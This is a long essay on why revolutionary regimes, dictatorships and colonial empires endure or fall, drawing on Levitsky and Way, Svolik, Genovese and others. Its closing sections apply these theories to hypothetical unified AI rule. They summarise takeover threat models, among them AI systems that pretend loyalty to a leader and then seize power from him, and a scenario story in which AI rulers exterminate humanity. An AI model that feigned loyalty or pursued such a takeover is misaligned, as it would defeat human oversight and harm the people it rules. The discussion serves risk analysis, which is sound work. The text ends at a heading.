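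Revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average and other dictatorships 15, according to *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020), The World's news report on a study of these regimes. *Revolution and Dictatorship* (Levitsky and Way, 2022), the book that followed the study, reports that 71 per cent of revolutionary regimes survived at least thirty years, compared with 19 per cent of the others. The 71 per cent excludes the revolutionary governments of Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, which fell within months. Including them lowers the figure to about 64 per cent, though the figure for other regimes also excludes very short-lived governments.

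Lachapelle and colleagues tested whether other factors could explain why revolutionary regimes last longer. After they allowed for income, growth, population and oil, a revolutionary regime's yearly risk of breakdown was about a quarter of another dictatorship's. It was about two-fifths when they also allowed for the type of regime, for example whether it had a ruling party. When they removed the six longest-lived revolutionary regimes (Mexico, the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Algeria) and allowed for regime type, the remaining difference could easily have been chance. This is a harsh check, since almost any group looks shorter-lived without its oldest members, but the finding does depend heavily on these six countries.

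### How war could unite an elite

In *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of their book, Levitsky and Way argue that these revolutionary regimes last because of the wars they provoke. Most revolutionaries take over a state that has fallen apart and have little to put in its place. In late 1917, for example, the Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside Russia's main cities. A cautious government in that position would look for allies, but revolutionaries with a strong ideology seize property, attack churches or try to spread the revolution abroad, and so make enemies who take up arms. Civil or foreign war followed seventeen of the twenty revolutions.

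A government that survives such a war comes out stronger. Fear of destruction makes anyone who breaks with the leadership look like a traitor. The rulers have to build a new army, and they give its command to comrades from the revolution, so generals and ministers are often the same people. Cuba's ragtag army grew from 5,000 to 300,000. War also gives the rulers a reason, and the means, to destroy rival parties, landowners and churches, which leaves a minister who wants to defect with nobody to join.

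Levitsky and Way cite Trotsky's conduct in the 1920s as one example. He was a civil war hero who despised Stalin, and many people thought him Lenin's natural successor. Yet after illness removed Lenin from power, Trotsky pledged loyalty to the three-man group around Stalin, even though it had excluded him. They attribute this to his fear of what the Western powers might do to a divided party.

The same regime survived a military disaster in 1941 that looked at least as bad as the one that had brought down the Tsar. Stalin had ignored repeated warnings of a German invasion, and within days of the attack he withdrew to his country house. By one account, when members of the Politburo (the party's top committee) came to see him, he seemed to expect them to arrest him. They kept him as leader. Levitsky and Way attribute this loyalty to cohesion created by the 1917 revolution, but Soviet leaders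 could also expect the Germans to kill them if the government fell. That fear alone may explain their loyalty.

### Did the wars really unite them?

Foreign or foreign-backed armies destroyed four of the twenty regimes: Finland's, Hungary's, Cambodia's under the Khmer Rouge and the Taliban's first government in Afghanistan. This raises a selection problem. Suppose ten new regimes go to war, five with united leaders and five with quarrelling ones, and the five quarrelling governments are destroyed. All the surviving governments would be united, but the war would not have made them so.

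Levitsky and Way have a partial answer. They note that the four regimes were in small countries exposed to invasion, so foreign powers might have brought them down even if their leaders had been united. They also compare the radicals with revolutionaries in Bolivia, Guinea-Bissau and Algeria, who softened their programmes and avoided that kind of war, but whose regimes all suffered coups or repeated splits. The Bolsheviks' history fits this pattern. In 1918 they quarrelled openly over whether to make peace with Germany, but in 1921, after the civil war and during a naval revolt at Kronstadt, they banned factions within the party. These cases are reasonable evidence that war can unite an elite, though they come from only a few countries.

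It is harder to tell which elites were united. Levitsky and Way call an elite cohesive if high officials rarely defect to the opposition, even in a crisis. Its members may still fight over who governs, which a stricter definition would count as a split. They even treat the purges of Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot as signs of cohesion, because the victims' colleagues did not break away. But frightened officials also keep quiet, as one would expect from Kuran's theory of hidden preferences. And Pol Pot's purges did cause defections. Hun Sen and other Khmer Rouge officers fled to Vietnam and returned with the army that overthrew him in 1979. As in the data on uprisings, late defections also make a regime that falls look less cohesive than it was.

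In his review of Levitsky and Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2023), Martin Dimitrov points out that only six of the twenty regimes developed a cohesive elite, a strong and loyal security force and a society without independent centres of power. Five of the six were plainly communist, and many scholars also classify the sixth, Angola, as communist. Rwanda and Eritrea have lasted without a cohesive elite. Dimitrov adds that most of the communist regimes in Eastern Europe had all three features without a revolution, but Levitsky and Way excluded them as being under foreign control. Communism may therefore explain some of what they attribute to revolution, but probably not all of it. When Lachapelle and colleagues controlled for communist rule, revolutionary regimes still had only about a third of the risk of breakdown that non-revolutionary regimes had.

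The political scientist Sheri Berman, in a review that Madan reposted as *How good it is to be bad*, objects to the exclusion of Fascist Italy and Nazi Germany. She argues that both had cohesive elites and powerful security forces, but that the war they provoked destroyed them instead of strengthening them. Germany fits her argument better than Italy, whose elite split in July 1943, after the Allies had landed in Sicily. The Fascist Grand Council voted against Mussolini, and the king dismissed him and had him arrested.

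Repression might also explain why these regimes last. Vietnam's intelligence agency mobilised as many as a million agents, and a government with that many informers might survive even if its leaders detested one another. Levitsky and Way would reply that the police and army are willing to act because the elite is cohesive. Cohesion and repression usually occur together in their cases, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Revolutions also did not always produce unusually large armies. Lachapelle and colleagues used a weighted average of similar countries to estimate how many soldiers each of six countries would have had without a revolution. Only Cuba ended up with a much larger army than its estimate.

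### Monarchies and communist regimes

Kailitz and Stockemer (2017), in *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, argue that an elite holds together when the official justification for the regime also justifies its members' privileges. Princes may fight over a throne, but none of them gains by abolishing the monarchy. A communist official has reason to stay loyal even if he doesn't believe in communism, because his career and his family's prospects depend on the party. Ministers who serve a personal dictator have weaker ties to the regime, since he can dismiss them at any time and they may do as well under his successor.

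They tested this on dictatorships between 1946 and 2009. The table gives their estimates of the risk that a typical regime of each type would break down in a given year.

| Type of regime | Yearly risk of breakdown | Yearly risk after also allowing for repression and legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling monarchy | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Communist | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| One-party, not communist | 13.6% | 10.0% |
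| Personal dictatorship | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Dictatorship with unfair elections | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Military | 26.7% | 4.1% |

The middle column fits Kailitz and Stockemer's theory well, but the last column fits it much less well, because a communist regime is hardly safer there than a personal dictatorship. That calculation covers only the years since the 1970s, and repression and legislatures are so closely correlated with regime type that it is hard to separate their effects. Still, it gives the argument from elite unity less support than they suggest.

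They also found that more repressive regimes were more likely to break down. This does not show that repression fails, because governments use more of it when they are in danger, and a regime that crushed its opponents a generation ago may need little visible violence now.

A united ruling group can also give up power. Military officers may agree among themselves to return to barracks, as Turkey's did in 1983, so a short-lived regime does not necessarily mean that its leaders were divided.

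Kailitz and Stockemer conclude that mass pressure, not elite conflict, eventually brought down most communist regimes and ruling monarchies. This is doubtful for the monarchies, since army officers overthrew the kings of Egypt in 1952, Iraq in 1958 and Libya in 1969, and the emperor of Ethiopia in 1974. Unity within a royal family does little to prevent a coup by officers from outside it.

### Why insiders turn on one another

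Most dictators who lose power by force or under threat lose it to their own colleagues. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) examined how 303 dictators left office unconstitutionally in the decades after the Second World War. Insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins acting alone killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

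These figures cover changes of leader, only about half of which also ended the regime in the data that Geddes and colleagues collected. The figures may also understate the importance of crowds, because protest can prompt generals to act, as in Casper and Tyson's model. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that, since the Cold War, coups have removed a smaller share of dictators and popular revolts a larger one. One likely reason is that military regimes fell from 38 per cent of autocracies to less than 10 per cent.

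Svolik attributes conflict among insiders to the lack of anyone who can enforce their agreements. Business partners can take a dispute to court, but no court has authority over a dictator and his allies. If he promises them half the ministries and then gives the posts to his nephews, they can only accept it or try to remove him. They also cannot see everything he does, so they have to guess whether he is keeping his word.

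A hypothetical example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose an ally's position is worth 40 to him if the ruler is honest and 10 if the ruler is secretly squeezing him out. A successful coup would be worth 60 to him and a failed one nothing, so a coup with an even chance of success is worth 30 on average. The ally does better to strike if he thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the ruler is cheating, so he may attack a ruler who has kept every promise.

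If the ruler has put his relatives in charge of the palace guard, a coup's chance of success falls to one in ten. A coup is then worth only 6, so the ally stays loyal even if he is certain that the ruler is cheating him. Rulers therefore have a reason to grab power before their allies notice, and allies have a reason to strike before a coup becomes too unlikely to succeed.

If the ruler wins this contest, the elite stops challenging him openly. From outside, it looks as united as an elite whose members trust each other. But the two may behave very differently when the ruler weakens or dies, because fear of him held the first one together.

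Svolik argues that regular party meetings and term limits can help ruling groups stay united, since they let allies see whether the ruler is keeping the agreement to share power. Such rules last only while the allies are strong enough to punish a ruler who breaks them. China was a standard example of orderly changes of leader in 2012, but its legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023.

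### The problem of succession

When a ruler dies or retires, members of the ruling group have to renegotiate every bargain among them. Naming an heir beforehand creates a rival who attracts followers and may not want to wait, but if the ruler names nobody, his colleagues have to prepare for a fight. Hereditary monarchies reduce the problem when a fixed rule, such as inheritance by the eldest son, makes it clear whom to back. A young heir also has time to wait.

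Under Mexico's ruling party, each president served a single six-year term and in practice chose the next one, so ambitious politicians who were passed over could hope to be chosen six years later. The arrangement broke down in 1987, when Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, the son of a former president, left the party after failing to change how it picked its candidate. He ran against it in 1988 and lost an election that many Mexicans thought fraudulent. The party held the presidency until 2000.

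Succession struggles in communist countries were often more violent but did less damage to the regime. Within four months of Stalin's death in 1953, his colleagues arrested the security chief, Lavrenti Beria, and later had him shot. A month after Mao died in 1976, his successors arrested his widow and three of her allies. Unlike Cárdenas, who could take his supporters into an election, the losers had no independent organisation to turn to.

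### What ended the revolutionary regimes

Eleven of the twenty revolutionary regimes had ended by 2022. Four lost the wars already mentioned, and soldiers overthrew those in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau. The other five, in Mexico, Nicaragua, Albania, Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, ended after their rulers allowed competitive elections. Crowds helped push Albania's rulers to allow them, but popular revolt alone did not end any of the eleven regimes.

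Age had weakened some of these regimes before they reformed. Levitsky and Way argue that an elite's cohesion fades sooner than the regime's other strengths. As the war grows distant and the founders die, ambition and patronage replace ideology and fear. The police and their informers can remain effective, but younger officers may be unwilling to fire on crowds. Levitsky and Way cite an unpublished study by Liudmilla Alexeyeva and Valery Chalidze, who found that Soviet governments used large-scale force against protest much less often from the mid-1960s, after the founding generation had died.

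In China, some of the founders were still alive when protesters filled Tiananmen Square in 1989. The leadership was divided, and the party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed martial law. Veterans of the Long March, the Communists' retreat of the 1930s, helped unite the party behind a crackdown. Zhao lost his post and the army cleared the square. Evidently, a revolt can fail despite a split at the top if one side wins quickly and the soldiers obey.

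### The Soviet collapse, 1985–91

By March 1985 three Soviet leaders had died in less than two and a half years. The Politburo then chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54 and the first leader born after the revolution. No faction was openly challenging the party's rule, and no mass movement opposed it. Gorbachev wanted to revive a stagnant economy and came to believe that party officials were obstructing him. He relaxed censorship, and in 1988 he persuaded the party to accept contested elections to a new parliament. He also cut back the central party staff who supervised the government and the republics.

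The leaders did disagree before those elections. In October 1987 Boris Yeltsin, the party chief in Moscow, attacked the slow pace of reform and soon lost his post. That would have finished his career in earlier decades, but in March 1989 he stood for the new parliament and won about 89 per cent of the vote in Moscow.

In 1990, elections in the republics gave politicians a base that the central leadership did not control. Lithuania declared independence in March. In June the Russian republic, led by Yeltsin, declared that its laws took precedence over Soviet ones, and in July he left the Communist Party. By 1991 two governments were competing for taxes and obedience in Moscow itself, which is what Tilly meant by a revolutionary situation.

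That August, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB detained Gorbachev to stop a treaty that would have given the republics more power. They sent tanks into Moscow, but crowds gathered to defend the Russian parliament, and the troops who were supposed to storm it held back. The coup collapsed within three days. Ukraine voted for independence on 1 December, and Gorbachev resigned on 25 December.

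Elite division therefore followed reform and then destroyed the state. George Anderson, reviewing Levitsky and Way's book, likewise thinks Gorbachev's reforms unintentionally removed the party's supports. The Soviet case also differs from Iran's because the Soviet elite quarrelled mainly over reform and the powers of the republics, rather than over how to handle a revolt already under way.

The argument that division came first could still hold if Soviet leaders were already privately at odds over the failing economy, but economic failure does not always divide an elite. Cuba's economy collapsed after it lost Soviet support, yet Levitsky and Way found no defections from the leadership of its Communist Party. China and Vietnam freed much of their economies without allowing contested national elections, and their parties stayed in power. But none of the three was a federation whose republics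 had their own governments and a legal right to leave, so they may have had less to fear from political reform than the Soviet Union did.

The Soviet party's discipline may have made its collapse easier. Its officials were used to obeying the general secretary, and they let him weaken their own institutions for about three years before any of them tried to remove him by force.

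## Revolt where rulers and ruled are separate peoples

The theories of Skocpol, Goldstone and the political-opportunity school mostly grew out of societies in which the powerful and the powerless belonged to one state. In Tehran and Cairo, soldiers faced crowds that could include their own relatives. Slaves on sugar estates, by contrast, rarely had relatives in the governor's garrison, and Vietnamese peasants had none in the French cabinet. A planter who joined a slave revolt would have turned against his own people, whereas an official who changed sides in Paris in 1789 risked his post.

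If revolts need a division at the top, rulers who are a separate people from their subjects should be very hard to remove. Slaves did almost always fail to overthrow their masters, with the great exception of Haiti, which became independent in 1804. But *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization*, a survey article, notes that by the 1980s nearly all Western colonies had become independent or joined another state as full members.

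### Genovese's conditions for slave revolt

The historian Eugene Genovese asked why the southern United States had fewer and smaller slave revolts than the Caribbean and Brazil. In *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979), he listed eight conditions that made a large revolt more likely. He did not rank them, and he thought slaves might take up arms anywhere and at any time.

| Condition | Caribbean and Brazil | Southern United States |
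|---|---|---|
| Masters absent or culturally remote | Many Caribbean owners lived abroad | Most owners lived on their plantations |
| Economic distress and famine | Frequent hunger | Farms grew much of their own food |
| Large holdings of slaves | Usually 100 to 200 on an estate | Usually about 20 |
| Rulers often divided | Repeated wars between colonial powers | Few open ruptures before 1861 |
| Slaves far outnumbered whites | About ten to one in Jamaica | Whites had a majority in most states |
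| African-born slaves outnumbered those born in the Americas | True for much longer | American-born slaves soon predominated |
| Room for independent black leaders | Easier on large estates and in towns | Preachers led, but mostly advised against revolt |
| Terrain where runaways could settle | Mountains and forests | A few large swamps |

The condition that rulers be divided covers both wars between slaveholding powers and struggles inside one of them. A false rumour of division could also start a revolt, as theories of political opportunity would predict, but it did not remove the garrison. Slaves on Tortola in 1790, in Barbados in 1816 and in Jamaica in 1831 rose because they believed that London had abolished slavery and that their masters were hiding the news.

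The historian Winthrop Jordan, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books in 1980, called it the best available discussion of the subject but found a case that its list of conditions did not seem to explain. On the coast and Sea Islands of South Carolina and Georgia, slaves outnumbered whites by about nine to one, plantations were large, and many owners spent months away. The list implies frequent revolts there, yet the area had only one major revolt in nearly two hundred years, the Stono Rebellion of 1739. Jordan also thought the condition about black leaders was a catch-all that overlapped with others.

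The dates suggest an answer to Jordan's puzzle. Genovese links Stono to the hostility between Britain and Spain, whose Florida colony offered freedom to runaways. Jordan himself says that slaves in the area escaped in large numbers only after federal troops invaded during the Civil War. He overlooks the thousands who fled to British lines during the American Revolution. Each time, the masters had a powerful enemy nearby. Division among the rulers may therefore have mattered more than most of the other conditions, which hardly changed between these dates.

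Genovese's evidence for this condition has a weakness. He describes the Caribbean as almost constantly at war, so a revolt there was likely to happen close to a war even if the two were unrelated. He did not count the wars during which slaves did not revolt. His examples of rulers who cooperated are more persuasive. In 1733, for instance, the Danes would probably have lost the island of St John to their slaves if French troops had not come from Martinique to help.

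### Distraction and bidding

A split among foreign rulers can help their subjects by drawing away troops and attention (distraction) or by making rival rulers compete for the subjects' support (bidding). Genovese's examples illustrate both, but he does not clearly separate them.

Palmares, a group of settlements of runaway slaves in north-eastern Brazil, grew while the Dutch and Portuguese were distracted by their war over the region in the seventeenth century, and for a long time afterwards the Portuguese army had more urgent work than suppressing it. Spain made its offer to the slaves of South Carolina to win their help in guarding its border. In Saint-Domingue, the colony that became Haiti, Toussaint Louverture served whichever European power offered most while he built an army of his own. During the American Civil War, the Union promised freedom to slaves in rebel territory and took about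 180,000 black men into its army.

When rulers are distracted, their subjects gain time but no promises, and that time runs out when the troops return, as they did at Palmares, which fell in 1695. When rulers compete for their subjects' support, the subjects can end up with weapons, military training and a promise of freedom. That promise is safe only while the ruler still needs them or they can defend their freedom themselves. The army Napoleon sent to restore slavery in Saint-Domingue failed because the former slaves by then had an experienced army of their own.

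A quarrel among the rulers helps a revolt only if they have few people to spare. Suppose that it takes 6,000 soldiers to hold a colony down and the rulers have 8,000. A quarrel that ties up 3,000 of them leaves the garrison 1,000 short. If the rulers had 20,000 soldiers, the same quarrel would still leave them with enough. In the southern United States, whites were a heavily armed majority with the federal army in reserve, which helps to explain why their ordinary political quarrels did not leave the plantations unguarded.

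Rival rulers will bid for their subjects' support only if the subjects have something the rulers need. If two rival governors had 4,000 men each, either might free 2,000 slaves who agreed to fight, because the recruits would give him a clear advantage. Neither would make the offer if he could hire 2,000 foreigners for less. Likewise, whether rival AI systems would ever bid for human support depends on what humans could offer them.

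Subjects' bargaining power also depends on what their rulers need from them. In Surinam in 1757, a rebel leader told a Dutch envoy that without the slaves' labour "your colony must drop to nothing". He was right, but a need for labour also gives masters a strong reason to keep people enslaved, and it gives workers bargaining power only if they can stop working or leave. A need for soldiers or taxes helps subjects more when a rival is near, because soldiers can take their weapons to the other side and taxpayers can pay the rival instead.

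United rulers can also bid for the support of some subjects by rewarding them for fighting the others. In 1772 the Dutch in Surinam freed about three hundred slaves, who became known as the Rangers, and sent them against a new revolt. The Rangers held the rebels back until troops arrived from Europe. They could not safely change sides, because the rebels executed any Rangers they captured. In Jamaica, communities of runaways won treaties that recognised their freedom, and agreed in return to catch new runaways. Relying on subjects thus exposes rulers to revolt, but it also gives them a way to divide the people they rule.

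### The French empire after 1940

Colonial empires offer a better test of the effect of disruption, because one government ruled many territories at once and lost control of only some of them. In *Empire Disrupted*, Lawrence (2013) argues that mass nationalist protest broke out in French colonies when a foreign invasion or France's own decision to grant autonomy interrupted French authority there.

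McAllister, MacDonald and colleagues (2015), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 18*, a discussion of Lawrence's research, report that foreign forces occupied eleven French colonies during the Second World War and that nine of these had nationalist outbursts. None of the 21 colonies that stayed under French control had one. If nine of these 32 colonies were picked at random, the chance that all nine would be occupied ones is about 1 in 510,000.

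That calculation treats each colony as an independent case, but neighbours often had the same occupier and could copy each other's protests. Some of the occupied colonies also had unusually strong traditions of self-rule. Morocco, Tunisia and Vietnam had been states before the French came, and each still had a monarch. The contrast is still too large to dismiss.

The French empire during the Second World War is evidence that a split among rulers is not enough by itself to cause revolt. After Germany defeated France in 1940, the Vichy government and Charles de Gaulle's Free French both claimed to be the lawful government, and colonial governors had to choose between them. This divided the ruling elite across the whole empire, but nationalist outbursts occurred only where France also lost control of the territory. In the terms of the general theories, state breakdown in the colony mattered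 more than elite division in France.

Lawrence also compiled a monthly record of nationalist incidents in Morocco from 1934 to 1956. Incidents were more likely when French authority was disrupted, and during these disruptions large demonstrations became more common than strikes or shop closures. Few people expected this. In *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism*, she quotes French officials who wrote in November 1942 that Moroccans' attachment to France was "deeper and more sincere than ever". American troops landed in Morocco that month, and the Independence Party formed just over a year later.

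Disruption gave people an opportunity to protest, but Lawrence attributed the demand for independence to France's refusal to grant political equality. Many colonial politicians had first asked for equality and turned to nationalism when France refused. They resembled Goldstone's frustrated claimants to office, since colonial rule had created a class of teachers and civil servants and then shut them out of power. Where France did extend political rights, as in Martinique, Guadeloupe and Réunion, few people called for independence. MacDonald objected that these territories were small and had been French for a long time. Lawrence replied by pointing to Senegal, where France gave citizenship to some parts of the colony and not others.

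MacDonald also raised two British cases. Britain never lost control of India, yet India had a mass nationalist movement after the war, while Britain regained Malaya quickly after the Japanese occupation. Lawrence answered that India's movement had begun well before the war and that a movement is easier to sustain than to start. Her answer is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why India's movement began, and she accepts that other shocks can create openings too. She also noted that Malaya did have nationalist protest after the Japanese invasion.

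Her reply about Malaya also shows that disruption may achieve little. The occupations had distracted the French, but France, too, regained control in Algeria and Madagascar, and only Syria and Lebanon won independence from it at the end of the war.

### Why so many colonies became independent at once

In *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, Strang (1991) found that across nearly five centuries of Western empires, the rate of decolonisation changed greatly from one historical period to another but hardly at all with a colony's age. This counts against the old theory that colonies break away as they mature, like fruit falling when ripe. Strang concluded that the main causes lay outside the colonies and included a dominant world power, the spread of anti-colonial ideas, and the example of colonies that had already become independent.

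Some colonies broke away when their rulers were distracted by war elsewhere. Most of Latin America, for example, became independent after the Napoleonic Wars had cut it off from Spain and Portugal. But descendants of European settlers led nearly all those movements, which makes them closer to a split within the ruling people than to a revolt by a separate one. In Africa, 33 colonies became independent between 1957 and 1966, most of them without a war.

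Strang's findings concern independence, which a colony can gain without a successful revolt. A government may leave a colony because the colony costs too much, even if its ministers are united and its troops obey. Strang (1994), in *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization*, adds a political reason for leaving. As voting and social rights spread in Britain and France, their governments were unwilling to give colonial subjects the same rights, but disliked crushing movements that appealed to Western principles.

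Foreign rulers can leave because they have somewhere else to live. Syria's generals had no such alternative, and neither did the white settlers of Algeria and Rhodesia. The settlers expected independence to end their privileges and fought to prevent it. A separate ruling people may therefore be easier to remove than a native elite if it governs from abroad, but harder to remove if it has settled among its subjects.

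### Which colonial governments were vulnerable

In *No Other Way Out*, Goodwin compared four colonies in South-East Asia. All had a Communist party, and all had experienced Western rule, Japanese occupation and an attempt by the colonial power to return. But Communists won power only in Vietnam. They failed in Malaya and the Philippines, and were weak in Indonesia during its war of independence.

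Goodwin's explanation is based on how the colonial power treated local politicians. Under what he calls inclusionary rule, local leaders could make independent demands and take part in decisions on the way to self-government. Under exclusionary rule, they could hold minor posts but had no such voice. Britain in Malaya and the United States in the Philippines worked with moderate politicians and handed power to them. France suppressed moderates in Vietnam, so people who wanted independence had little choice but to support the armed Communists.

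The Japanese occupation widened the difference between Indonesia and Vietnam. In Indonesia, Japan encouraged non-Communist nationalists, who later led the war against the Dutch. In Vietnam, Japan left French officials in charge until the Second World War was almost over. A new ruler's search for local support thus helped decide who would lead the independence movement.

Goodwin's theory is better at explaining who took power than whether colonial rule ended. The Philippines became independent in 1946, Indonesia in 1949 and Malaya in 1957, and France left Vietnam after its defeat in 1954. Inclusion let Britain and the United States protect their economic and military interests, but it did not preserve their rule.

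Britain had less trouble than France finding soldiers. In Malaya, Britain had about 70,000 police, most of them Malay, and a home guard of 225,000 against perhaps 10,000 guerrillas, who came mainly from the Chinese minority. France's force in Vietnam reached 190,000, but only 60,000 were from France. Because the French public opposed wider conscription, France also created a Vietnamese army, which grew to 100,000. France therefore depended on the obedience of people it had refused to share power with, and it still could not hold the countryside.

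Goodwin notes that colonial rebels usually won by wearing down the ruling country's will to continue, often over many years. He does not claim that local recruits decided these wars. Vietnam's Communists also received weapons from China, while the guerrillas in Malaya got no significant foreign help.

Foran, in *Taking Power* (2005), thinks that anti-colonial revolutions have much the same pattern of causes as the revolutions in Mexico, China, Cuba, Iran and Nicaragua, and differ mainly in that the government that falls is foreign. This supports applying the general theories to colonies, but the elite split that matters may then occur in another country. In Angola and Mozambique, two of Foran's five anti-colonial cases, rebels had fought Portugal since 1961 and 1964 respectively without defeating its army. In April 1974, officers tired of these wars overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon, and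 both colonies became independent the following year. The rebels had helped to divide a ruling elite in which they had almost no relatives or friends.

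## What the theories predict for AI systems that rule as one

Colonial rulers were a separate people from their subjects, but they still needed local soldiers, taxpayers and labourers, and most of them answered to a government at home that could tire of the cost. AI systems that ruled a country might need none of these people. They would then lack many of the weaknesses that have let revolts succeed.

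Under unified AI rule, which has never existed, AI systems would hold decisive power in their own right, act as one body and need little human labour. Skocpol, Goldstone and the scholars of political opportunity built their theories on states run by people, so any prediction about AI rulers is an inference from their work. Several other authors have argued directly that automation could let rulers govern without human consent, though most had human rulers in mind.

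### AI as ruler and AI as instrument

A dictator who rules through obedient machines is a different case, because he still has rivals and will eventually die. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators now rely on supporters who can abandon them, and that AI that obeys a dictator could end this reliance. Until then, his human allies could still split. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that novel weapons matter less than ordinary politics, which a leader would use to consolidate power before AI made his position permanent. If so, the usual theories of elite division apply in full to the early stage, when there is still time to stop him.

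Rule through AI also requires that the machines obey. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of how AI might centralise power, assumes that engineers have largely solved this problem. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) doubts that they will, and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure. A state cannot put an AI agent on trial or frighten it with prison, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense. Automation would also leave more citizens redundant and angry. A dictator therefore has good reason to worry, but his subjects might not regain power if the machines escaped his control.

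AI systems could therefore replace the human leader who rules through them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes a leader who seizes power with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and then loses it to them. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes a hypothetical dictator who directs an AI system to keep pursuing his goals after his death, when it would fully control the army and surveillance. No living person would then be in charge, so this would be a form of unified AI rule even though a human had chosen the goals.

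*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tells a more detailed story. Two AI systems announce that they are the new government, and a large minority of people accept them, including employees of the company that built their robots. A global war follows between people who accept AI rule and people who reject it. The survivors live pleasantly under AI control and do not notice their rulers building a robot economy that can run without them, and the rulers then exterminate them. The story illustrates a possible sequence of events and is not evidence that it will happen. It does show why timing matters for theories of revolt, since the AI systems have human allies who could change sides during the war but none by the end.

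People might also lose power without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which firms and governments hand over one task after another to machines because machines do them better. The AI systems need not coordinate, so this outcome covers more cases than unified AI rule.

### Why automation might end the need for consent

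Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on the spread of the vote and concludes that elites historically shared power largely because they needed mass armies, taxes to pay for wars, and educated workers. He doubts that fear of an armed public was the main reason, since countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans, for example, had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's help to remove Qadhafi.

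On this account, people gained rights more by being useful than by being dangerous, and automation threatens their usefulness. But von Knebel also cites research that traces several European reforms to fear of unrest. The British prime minister Earl Grey reportedly said that electoral reform was meant to prevent the need for revolution. A ruler who could easily put down any revolt would lose that motive for reform too.

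Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the everyday running of a state. Governments live on taxes from people's work, so they have reason to keep people educated and productive. They also recruit their police and soldiers from the population, so they cannot mistreat it too badly, and individual soldiers can refuse orders. If machines did the work and the policing, both restraints would weaken. An AI-run security force might also predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. Nobody would have to plan this shift, because states that kept people in their armies and ministries would fear falling behind states that did not.

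Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to a rentier state. The Shah's Iran was a rentier state and still fell, but the Shah depended on oil workers, who went on strike, and on soldiers, who eventually stopped fighting for him. An automated state would depend on neither, so it could probably ignore its subjects more than oil states have.

Forethought argues that AI could also replace the ruler's own circle. Successful coups have needed at least a few battalions, but a person who controlled enough autonomous weapons would need no soldiers. He could use AI systems to replace strikers and civil servants, and later the allies who had helped him take power. A ruler without human insiders would also avoid being overthrown by them, which Svolik found to be the most common danger to dictators.

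Such a ruler would still grow old and need a successor. The economist Bryan Caplan examined this problem in his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008). In extracts published on Econlib (2005), he asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thought regimes could last if they controlled the succession. But a regime that competes with freer countries will fall behind unless its future leaders learn about those countries, and what they learn may weaken their commitment to the regime. He concluded that the great dangers were any technology that helped solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government.

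Caplan later used Gorbachev as an example in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*. He thinks Gorbachev did not realise how dangerous his reforms were until only mass murder could have kept him in power, and that he was too squeamish to commit it. Caplan's argument fits the revolutionary dictatorships fairly well, since most of those that ended had either lost a war or allowed competitive elections.

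An AI system would not have to hand power to a more squeamish successor. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, could preserve a set of goals for an extremely long time. The officials who apply a human constitution die, and their successors read it differently. Because an AI system's goals exist as data, other AI systems could keep many copies, compare them and correct any that had changed, much as computers already correct errors in stored files. An institution built this way might pursue the same aims for millions of years if no outside power could destroy it.

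This argument concerns what is technically feasible, and estimates of how likely it is vary with what people count. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists AGI-enforced institutions among several lasting changes he considers fairly likely within present lifetimes, though he is not confident that they will happen. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes the collapse of democratic institutions under a radically concentrated economy as a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome. A highly simplified calculation by 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, but that figure includes regimes led by people, so it is not an estimate for unified AI rule.

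### State breakdown without landlords

In Skocpol's theory, a landowning class can stop a state from raising money. AI rulers would face no such class. They would control the mines, farms and power stations directly, and no court of wealthy judges could refuse them a tax. In this respect they would resemble the officials of Meiji Japan, who had no estates of their own to protect.

In Skocpol's theory, a state ruled by AI systems that never disagree could still break down, as Russia's did in 1917, when the war overwhelmed the government even though landowners had not blocked it. The most likely enemy would be another country with powerful AI. A technical failure could have the same effect as a military defeat if it disabled the machines that collected information and enforced orders.

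It is less certain that people could take advantage of the breakdown. In Skocpol's theory, a social revolution also needs people who can organise a revolt, as French villagers could in 1789 and most Chinese peasants could not in 1911. The subjects of AI rulers might be even less able to revolt than those peasants. If automated systems supplied their food and water, the failure that freed them from the police could also cut off those supplies. A foreign power that had won the war might also install its own government, as Vietnam did in Cambodia in 1979.

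### Elite pressure without claimants

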